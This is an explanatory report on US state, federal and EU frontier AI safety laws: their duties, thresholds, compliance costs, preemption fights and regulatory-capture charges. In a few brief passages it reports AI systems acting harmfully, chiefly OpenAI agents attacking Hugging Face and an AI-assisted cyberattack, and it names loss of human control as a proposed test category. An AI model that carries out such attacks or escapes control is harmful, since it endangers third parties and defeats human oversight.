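# Does AI safety regulation threaten innovation and jobs, or would a catastrophe do more harm?

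## What do frontier AI safety laws require, and who opposes them?

A frontier AI safety law requires companies that build the most capable AI models to assess, disclose or reduce the risk that those models cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a crippling cyberattack. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. The European Union imposes similar duties through its AI Act, a much broader law covering many kinds of AI. As of early December 2026, the United States Congress had several proposals before it but had passed none.

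Opponents say these laws slow innovation, cost jobs, entrench the large companies that can afford the lawyers to comply, and help China. Supporters reply that a serious accident would set the industry back further than compliance could, because the public would turn against the technology, investors would pull out, and legislators would rush to write harsher rules. The strength of either argument depends first on what the laws require companies to do.

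### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training, which can be counted. During training, computers use simple arithmetic operations to adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Most American bills still use that threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

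Under the state laws, any company that trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and has some duties. One with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains this distinction in detail. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model is normally neither.

California's law, and the New York and Illinois laws that followed it, define a catastrophe as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Dangerous events below that threshold are classed as incidents, and developers must report the serious ones.

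### The four duties

The laws mainly require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous abilities, how much risk it will accept, how it guards the model's weights against theft, and who inside the company decides whether to go ahead. The company must review it at least once a year.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on it, often called a model card. The report must list the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and disclose whether outsiders took part in them.

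Developers must tell the authorities if someone steals a model's weights or a model behaves in a way that suggests a risk of catastrophe, much as many companies must already report data breaches. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours. Published comparisons disagree about the deadline in Illinois, which the Future of Privacy Forum lists as 72 hours and CSIS lists as 15 days.

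Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills also included outside checks, but legislators removed them, in New York after fierce opposition. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, but New York's final text does not.

None of the three laws requires a company to ask permission before releasing a model. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large.

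Even some supporters of these laws think they require too little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's law by publishing a barebones framework in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. He also expects problems in Illinois, where AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, because auditors will compete to be the least demanding. A requirement that a company can meet with a few vague pages costs the company little and does little to protect the public.

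### From SB 1047 to the laws in force

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the most demanding of the American bills, sponsored by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies that rent out computing power to verify their customers' identities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after heavy pushback from industry. Among his stated reasons was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous.

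Newsom then commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around disclosure. Newsom signed it in September 2025. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown switch and its provisions on developer liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that bills in New York and Michigan also left out such liability provisions. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter measure and ended up close to SB 53.

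California's SB 1047 and SB 53 differ more than they may seem to. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome, so a forecast of the damage it would have done is weak evidence about SB 53.

The EU's AI Act places light documentation and copyright duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. From 10²⁵ operations, developers must also evaluate their models, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice details these duties and lists risks for developers to consider that no American law covers, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

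| Law | Who is covered | Outside audit | Deadline for incident reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train; some costly fine-tuned versions | Yes | 72 hours | Never became law; veto in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶; full duties above $500 million revenue | Optional | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | In force since January 1, 2026 |
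| New York RAISE Act (2025) | As SB 53 | Optional | 72 hours | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315 (2026) | As SB 53 | Yes | 72 hours (Future of Privacy Forum) or 15 days (CSIS) | Enacted |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (2024) | Full duties from 10²⁵, or by official designation | Under the voluntary code, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days by severity, under the code | Duties in force since August 2025 |
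| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Models above 10²⁶ and revenue above $50 million; full duties above $500 million | Yes, every six months | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Not law; frontier provisions now in a separate House bill |

UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* confirms that SB 53 took effect in January 2026, although CSIS puts the date a year later. The Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June. By late October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted all three state laws as enacted.

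The federal proposal has moved more slowly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft for comment on June 4. On July 23 they introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill was referred to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action as of early September. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Targeted News Service reported that on November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, but not yet the full text.

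That bill is stronger than any state law in at least one respect. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the official summary of the July version, describes emergency orders that would let the government restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

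### Does the compute threshold still find the frontier?

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. About fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concluded from that list that SB 53 would in practice reach two developers. Journalists have assumed that such rules would reach more companies. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), for instance, described the June draft as ordering audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, although the draft uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 53.

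On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations. He also wrote that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had raised capabilities more than anything else in recent years.

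On a plain reading of the state definitions, a Claude model below the computation threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is, and Anthropic does not have to produce a model report on it. The company may still be covered, because "most" allows for a Claude model above the threshold, and one such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer that must publish a framework. The legal count may also differ from Kaplan's, because SB 53 adds the computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to that of the original run, and his figure may not.

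Anthropic already publishes frameworks and model cards voluntarily, so little information is probably lost for now. The gap matters more for a company that would rather not publish them. It also supports part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, although the law he signed a year later uses the same compute threshold.

Lawmakers have ways to close the gap. The EU's lower threshold covers far more models, and its AI Office can designate a model that falls below it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department adjust the threshold by rule, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The June draft calls for yearly recommendations on whether to update the definitions, and SB 53 has a similar review. But a lower threshold brings in smaller developers, whom opponents worry about most. As they stand, the American laws cover fewer models than the public debate suggests, which limits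 both their costs and their benefits.

### Laws that people count with them

Frontier safety laws apply only to the companies that train the largest AI models. Much of the argument about "AI regulation" concerns other laws, which can apply to businesses that merely use AI, such as a hospital or an employer that screens job applications. Some of these laws forbid discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, as Colorado's AI law set out to do. Others protect personal data or children who talk to chatbots.

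The totals that opponents quote usually mix all of these categories. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, including over 130 in New York alone (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). CSIS's comparison of frontier bills covers six from the states, three of which are now law. The White House has also mixed categories, naming Colorado's act and New York's RAISE Act together as examples of "woke" state laws in its defense of a single federal standard (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus*).

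Bills from supporters of AI safety laws can also mix safety rules with other measures. The Great American AI Act's 45 sections include school programs on AI and a requirement to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. An estimate of the whole draft's cost would therefore cover more than its safety provisions.

### The dispute over preemption

Many opponents object less to any single requirement than to fifty states each writing their own rules. They call the result a patchwork, because one company must comply with many different laws at once. They favor preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

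Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt in Congress later failed. In December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws.

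Some opponents also object to state AI laws on constitutional grounds. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that a state may not burden interstate trade excessively even where Congress has passed no law. They think some state bills, including proposals in California and New York, risk imposing costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh the local benefit.

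Under the June draft, Congress would adopt the state-style duties and add licensed auditors. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but keep state laws on how companies offer or use AI after release. Bullock would accept replacing the three state safety laws with a solid federal one, but he thinks a court would read the clause as blocking more than those three laws, so he judged the draft worse than nothing. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the same difficulty with chatbot laws, because a rule about what a chatbot may say to a child can force a company to change how it trains the chatbot.

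The FRONTIER Act's sponsors narrowed the clause in July to new state duties on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft would override state AI laws, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

The patchwork of state frontier safety laws is small so far. The three laws have nearly identical disclosure provisions. They differ on deadlines, penalties, audits and some filings with state agencies, but a company could handle most of these differences by following the strictest version. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger against the hundreds of other AI bills, or against frontier laws that states have yet to write.

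### Who holds which position

Investors and free-market groups make up much of the opposition. Thierer testified that a patchwork of state rules would be like America shooting itself in the foot at the start of a race with China. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* lists the California and New York safety laws among misguided mandates spreading from state to state. But free-market groups are divided. The American Enterprise Institute, which usually favors light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point."

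The Trump administration has consistently fought state laws but wavered on federal ones. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor and Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules that govern it to suit itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and officials began to discuss mandatory review before release. Trump's June order made the review voluntary, though the same month the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By November Trump was telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

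The AI companies are harder to classify as supporters or opponents. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, when few governments had any rules. On November 30, 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They addressed the proposal to other labs, and an agreement among companies is not a law. Anthropic has published a draft transparency law for legislators to adopt, which would cover only the largest developers. The suspicion that these companies support regulation to hurt smaller rivals is fair up to a point, since the enacted laws largely require what the leading companies were already doing. But the same laws exempt small rivals from most or all of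 the duties, so they are unlikely to drive those rivals out.

Safety organizations want stricter rules than the companies do. One group complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates attacked the draft because it would freeze state laws. Several safety groups and parts of the industry have endorsed the narrower FRONTIER Act.

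Views on AI safety legislation don't divide neatly by party. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On September 16, ten House members, three of them Republicans, urged their leaders to pass AI legislation after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) quotes their letter, which describes recent incidents as "warning shots before true catastrophes occur."

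Both camps also put money into the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, chiefly from Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman, the OpenAI president who later proposed limits on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future's initial commitments were at least five times Anthropic's pledge, though both figures are sums promised before the campaign rather than totals spent by election day.

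## How could a safety law slow AI innovation?

Opponents of safety laws describe at least six ways a law could slow innovation. It could divert money and staff from research, delay the release of new models, or make companies afraid of lawsuits. It could also burden small entrants most, discourage developers from publishing their models' weights, or lock in safety practices that turn out to be useless. All six can happen, but each depends on a particular kind of provision, and current state laws contain few such provisions.

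California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required AI developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm and let the state sue those who did not. SB 53, which he signed a year later, instead mainly requires them to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

| Way of slowing innovation | What the law must do | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
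|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted money and staff | Require substantial work that companies would not do anyway | Yes: yearly audits, shutdown capability, safety protocols | Slightly: most large developers already published similar documents |
| Delay before release | Make a release wait for a test or a permit | Partly: no permit, but a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk" | No |
| Fear of lawsuits | Attach large penalties to a vague standard | Yes | Slightly: capped fines for fairly clear duties |
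| Burden on small entrants | Give small companies the same duties as large ones | Only those that spend over $100 million training a model | Slightly: lighter duties below $500 million in revenue |
| Fewer open-weight releases | Hold developers responsible for copies they do not control | Yes | No |
| Outdated rules | Fix definitions or tests in the statute | Partly | Mainly the definition of a frontier model |

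### Money and staff diverted from research

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, calls differing state rules "a tax on experimentation" in the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*. In his account, the internet grew quickly because light regulation kept the fixed costs of entry low, so people could test an idea before regulatory procedures stopped it. Conflicting state rules raise those costs, he argues, because a national company must either build the strictest state's rules into every product or sell different versions in different states.

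This slows research only if the law demands a lot of work the company would not have done anyway. Laye's examples may well meet that test. He says Colorado's AI law forces banks, insurers and health systems to re-engineer their models for one state or withdraw features everywhere. He also thinks Nevada and Illinois have restricted AI therapy so broadly that they may deter harmless tools, such as those that screen patients or direct people in crisis to help.

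None of those is a frontier safety law. For frontier models, Laye recommends public safety protocols, prompt incident reports and whistleblower protections, applied to the handful of companies that train the largest ones. SB 53 contains nearly the same measures. The leading developers were already publishing frameworks and model cards, so the law mostly adds legal review and filing deadlines. Illinois adds more work, because an outside audit takes up the time of specialists who would otherwise be testing models.

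### Delay before release

Delay could hurt a developer more than paperwork does. Competitors release new models every few months, so a model that waits half a year for approval may be out of date by the time it is released. David Sacks, the investor and Trump adviser, made this argument in August 2026, writing that a regulatory agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval." He called the agency "a DMV for AI," after the offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the exchange.

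A law can create a queue only if it makes companies wait for something. The three state laws do not make companies wait, although the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop a release.

Sacks's objection applies better to what Anthropic wants next. In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for an AI regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his plan, qualified outsiders would have to test any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

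In the same essay, Amodei complains that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American and European regulators, partly because their rules assume that most candidates will not work. He worries that AI will lead to more new drugs than these agencies can handle. An AI testing agency could fall behind in the same way if developers produced models faster than it could hire testers. Amodei would allow government-approved private testers, which would add testing capacity.

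Kahn replies to Sacks that many regulated industries remain competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety, labor and liability rules, and most people accept that drivers need licenses. This is a fair reply to the claim that regulation kills competition. It is weaker on delay, because a three-month wait could leave an AI product behind newer technology, a risk restaurants don't face.

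Companies can also face delays without a safety law, as Anthropic did in June when the government restricted Claude Fable 5. Anthropic would have had a better idea of what to expect under a statute with published criteria and a right to a hearing.

### Fear of lawsuits

A vague duty with a large penalty can deter lawful work. A company that cannot predict how a court will judge its precautions may hold back a model that would have harmed nobody. The California Chamber of Commerce made a general version of this complaint after the veto of SB 1047, saying the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and asking for clear, consistent definitions in future laws.

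SB 1047 gave companies reason to worry. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused death, injury or serious damage, and sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. Courts apply a standard of reasonable care in every industry, as the bill's supporters pointed out, but outside AI they can usually judge it by established practice. In 2024 there was no settled way to test how much an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon.

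SB 53 mostly avoids the problem. A developer can easily tell whether it has published a framework or filed a report, and the fine for failing to do so is modest. It is harder to tell whether a developer has followed its framework, since reasonable people may disagree about whether it has kept a loosely worded promise. This uncertainty is more likely to discourage candor than research. A company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer, and xAI's barebones framework suggests that the state will accept a framework with very few.

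Clear rules may even help companies raise money. An investor can include the cost of a capped fine and a yearly audit in a financial forecast, but can only guess at the outcome of a lawsuit under an untested standard. Opponents partly agree. Laye, for example, also wants "clear, uniform, and enforceable constraints." The benefit would shrink quickly if state legislators kept changing the rules.

### Burdens on small entrants

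A fixed cost hurts a small company more than a large one. If compliance cost $1 million a year, it would consume 0.2% of the revenue of a company with sales of $500 million and 10% of the revenue of one with $10 million. For this reason, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* warns that more regulation would "entrench Anthropic while systematically undermining its competitors."

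Amodei replied to this kind of charge in a post on X in August. He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. He said SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost, and that Anthropic had objected that SB 1047's threshold was too low.

He overstates the exemption in SB 53, since any company that trains a model above the compute threshold has to publish a model report and disclose serious incidents, whatever its revenue. But few start-ups train such models. SB 1047 paired the same compute threshold with a training cost of $100 million, and a company that can spend that much on one model can also afford to write a report about it.

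The exemption could weaken over time. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Legislators would then have to raise the threshold to keep those companies exempt, while others want it lowered to cover capable models that fall below it.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Critics of safety laws often call these models open-source. Publishing the weights lets researchers and small companies build on expensive work without asking permission. But the developer cannot take the weights back, see what people do with them, or stop someone from training the safeguards away. If a law holds the developer responsible for how others use and modify the model, publishing the weights creates an open-ended legal risk.

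Many opponents suspect this is the purpose of the laws. In November 2025, Anthropic publicized a cyberattack that used AI, and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut responded with alarm. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun saw the warning as a way to manipulate legislators into limiting open-source models.

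Critics of SB 1047 had a good objection that it would burden developers who released open-weight models. The bill's duty of care extended to copies of a model and to lightly modified versions. Responsibility passed to someone else only if they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, which means further training on new data. A developer that published its weights would therefore have had to take reasonable care over changes it could neither see nor prevent. The shutdown provision was less of a threat than it sounded, because the final text covered only copies the developer controlled.

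SB 53 imposes no such duty. An open-weight developer may have to explain publicly how it will manage catastrophic risk once others can remove the safeguards, which could be embarrassing, but it can still release the weights after publishing its framework and model report.

Mandatory testing would be much harder on open models if regulators could block releases. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, so it would want more proof of safety before release. Amodei says good rules would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks, and he supports testing them as they approach the frontier.

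Amodei also doubts that open weights spread power very widely, since whoever owns the most chips can still make the most use of them. In a post that Kahn quotes, Sacks accused Amodei of wanting to keep frontier AI out of most people's hands and called the technology "too powerful to centralize." Even if Amodei is right about chips, restricting open weights could still slow innovation. A university laboratory with a few rented chips can inspect and alter an open model, which it cannot do with a model it reaches only through a company's website.

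### Rules written too early

Amodei supports regulation, but his June essay cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily. Legislators who act early may therefore regulate the wrong thing.

Amodei writes that when a company gives itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, those that hardly matter may well take 95% of the compliance effort (an illustrative figure), while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He says this has happened several times with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than legislators can rewrite a law. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that the definitions in current bills may not fit future models.

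One definition in the American laws is already outdated. According to Jared Kaplan, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fall below the laws' compute threshold. This made the laws looser, so it harmed safety more than innovation. An outdated test would instead slow innovation, because companies would have to keep running it after it had stopped providing useful information.

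Disclosure laws reduce this danger because developers choose their own tests and can change them as the evidence changes. That is why Amodei backed transparency laws rather than mandatory testing in 2025. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding tests. His proposal would limit the government's blocking power to the four listed dangers, to guard against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. This limit protects developers, but it is also the sort of fixed list he warns about, and it may omit the next serious danger.

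### Is the safety campaign an attempt at regulatory capture?

*Against AI regulatory capture*, a 2026 opinion column in The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a well-known example of capture. The board regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier, as the major national airlines were called. The established airlines benefited because nobody could compete with them on the main routes without the board's permission.

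Sacks had accused Anthropic of similar aims for about a year before OpenAI became involved in the dispute in September 2026. That month Amodei argued for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common rules for companies in democracies, and coordination with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably. Amodei also wrote that to coordinate their pace, companies would need an antitrust waiver, an exemption from the laws against collusion between competitors.

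Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for a waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. By October, critics were saying that the safety campaign was meant to sideline American companies that favor open models (Hallas, 2026, *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*).

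Amodei's main answer, which he gave in August, was that Anthropic's preferred rules would restrain only the best models and leave everyone else free to catch up, which "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs." Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. This partly answers the complaint that the companies wanted a legal favor before they would slow down, but Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs now use the remark as evidence of an agreement.

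The charge of regulatory capture does not fit the enacted state laws well, because they give no board the power to keep out new companies and they put lighter requirements on small companies than on large ones. The charge is more plausible against proposals to pace AI development. A limit on the most capable models would let competitors catch up with the leading companies but not overtake them while the limit lasted. A company that already has the customers might be content with that, especially if it could also spend less on competing.

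Some people who want much stricter regulation also suspect regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the government would be requiring tests that Anthropic already runs. Karpf particularly distrusts the evaluators who would be embedded in AI companies. He argues that evaluators whom the companies pay well will depend on the companies they are judging, while those who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will soon apply for the engineers' jobs. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He thinks bank supervisors do better because the government requires them and can impose severe fines.

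Sacks expects captured rules to be too strict for rivals to meet, while Karpf expects them to be so lenient that the leading developers barely notice. Lenient rules would do little harm to innovation but would make the laws much less useful. The state laws look more like what Karpf describes, particularly in Illinois, where developers choose and pay their own auditors.

### Would product liability do less harm?

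Sacks would rather rely on product liability law, which lets people sue the maker of a defective product that injures them. He argues that liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote in September, as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. He said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic," in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

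Liability has advantages over rules set in advance. Companies do not have to wait for permission, and legislators do not have to guess which tests will matter in three years. Companies whose products harm nobody should pay little. Josh Marshall, who wrote the Talking Points Memo piece and does not admire Sacks, agrees that liability is a key issue. He blames many of Big Tech's problems on externalities, the costs a company imposes on other people.

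Broad liability could do more damage to ordinary AI products than any disclosure law. In *AI #138 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi considered a rule that would let people sue whenever a chatbot's advice led to harm, and concluded that even restricted chatbots probably could not survive it. He also quoted the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who thinks that under such a standard "we just won't get LLMs to use." (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind most chatbots.) A narrower rule would deter companies less, but they would still have to wait for courts to define its limits.

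Product liability generally doesn't exempt small companies either. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would almost certainly not be covered by SB 53, but it can face the same kind of lawsuit as OpenAI. An open-weight developer could spend years in court over whether it or the person who modified its model was responsible for an injury. Opponents objected to SB 1047 partly because courts would have judged a developer's precautions after the event, and product liability can create much the same uncertainty.

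Liability also works worst for catastrophes. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so if one with $50 million in assets and no insurance causes $1 billion in damage, its victims recover at most 5% of their losses, and its owners have little reason to care about the other 95%. Victims would also have to show that the model was defective and caused their injuries, which could be very hard if a criminal had used it to plan an attack.

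Liability would therefore probably slow innovation less than a licensing agency with long queues, but more than the disclosure laws that the states have passed. Governments can also combine liability with regulation. From December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person must prove a defect but not carelessness. The AI Act's duties will still apply. The American state laws also leave product liability in place, and they may make it more effective, because a published framework or an incident report can help a court establish what a developer knew before the harm occurred.

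## How much does compliance cost an AI developer?

The paperwork that a state frontier safety law requires probably costs a large AI developer between tens of thousands of dollars and about $1 million a year. The European Union's testing duties may add more than $1 million for each new model. These figures are forecasts rather than records of actual spending, and some come from chatbots, so the true costs could easily be several times higher or lower. That uncertainty hardly matters for a company like Anthropic, but a start-up's compliance costs depend almost entirely on whether the law applies to it.

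### Paperwork under the state laws

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025), whose job is to protect the state budget, estimated what SB 53 would cost the state but not what it would cost developers. It expected the state's Justice Department to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, on eight staff and outside consultants.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute asked leading chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so even the highest figure is less than one and a half jobs, which is low for an estimate published by an opponent of the bill. Rinehart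 thinks the wide range shows how unpredictable the law could be.

Asking a chatbot is a weak way to estimate compliance hours, though. The *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, which Claude wrote for an unnamed user, gives totals close to Rinehart's upper figures and breaks them down by task. Its first-year estimate includes 400 to 600 hours for writing the safety protocol, 400 to 500 for legal work and 300 to 400 for dealing with an outside auditor. But the first-year tasks add up to 1,900 to 2,600 hours, not the stated 2,100 to 2,800, and the tasks for later years add up to 800 to 1,115, not the stated 1,200 to 1,600.

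Both estimates are also based on the bill before legislators dropped the audit and the employee protections. The maximum fines in the final law are a tenth of their original size, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Without the audit and the employee protections, the tasks in Claude's list take about 1,400 to 1,950 hours in the first year and 540 to 755 hours a year after that.

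The cost of those hours depends heavily on who does the work. In an earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart cites an official average wage of $56.40 an hour for similar compliance work in California and a market rate of $395 an hour for a contract software engineer. At those rates, his estimate for the RAISE Act ranges from about $60,000 to $1.1 million in the first year and from about $16,000 to $630,000 in each later year.

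Official forecasts are not much more reliable. Under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies. That is 333 hours each if 15 companies report, or 1,000 each if only five do. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said the 5,000-hour estimate was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, or more than $1,700 for each of the 333 hours.

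When Rinehart asked three chatbots how long complying with the same rule would take in the first year, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. The chatbots also mostly gave higher figures than officials for California's new privacy rules. Rinehart suspects that governments underestimate compliance costs, but the chatbots may equally be overestimating them. He also cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found large errors in both directions. One agency had underestimated the burden of a form by as much as $270 million, and another had overestimated the time required by more than 12 million hours.

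### Testing under the EU AI Act

Europe's rules cost more because they require developers to test their most powerful models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the extra cost per model from public data, expert interviews and the costs of similar checks on cars and medical devices. The Future Society wanted stricter rules than negotiators were then considering, so it had a reason to find the costs low. But it made some cautious assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and five additional staff per model for at least three months.

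For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the company's own tests would cost about €640,000, outside tests €410,000, and documents and a quality management system (written procedures for checking that a product meets the rules) €360,000. The total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of what the group thought a company would have to invest to build it. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computation, the total falls only to about €820,000, and its share of the investment rises to 1.34%.

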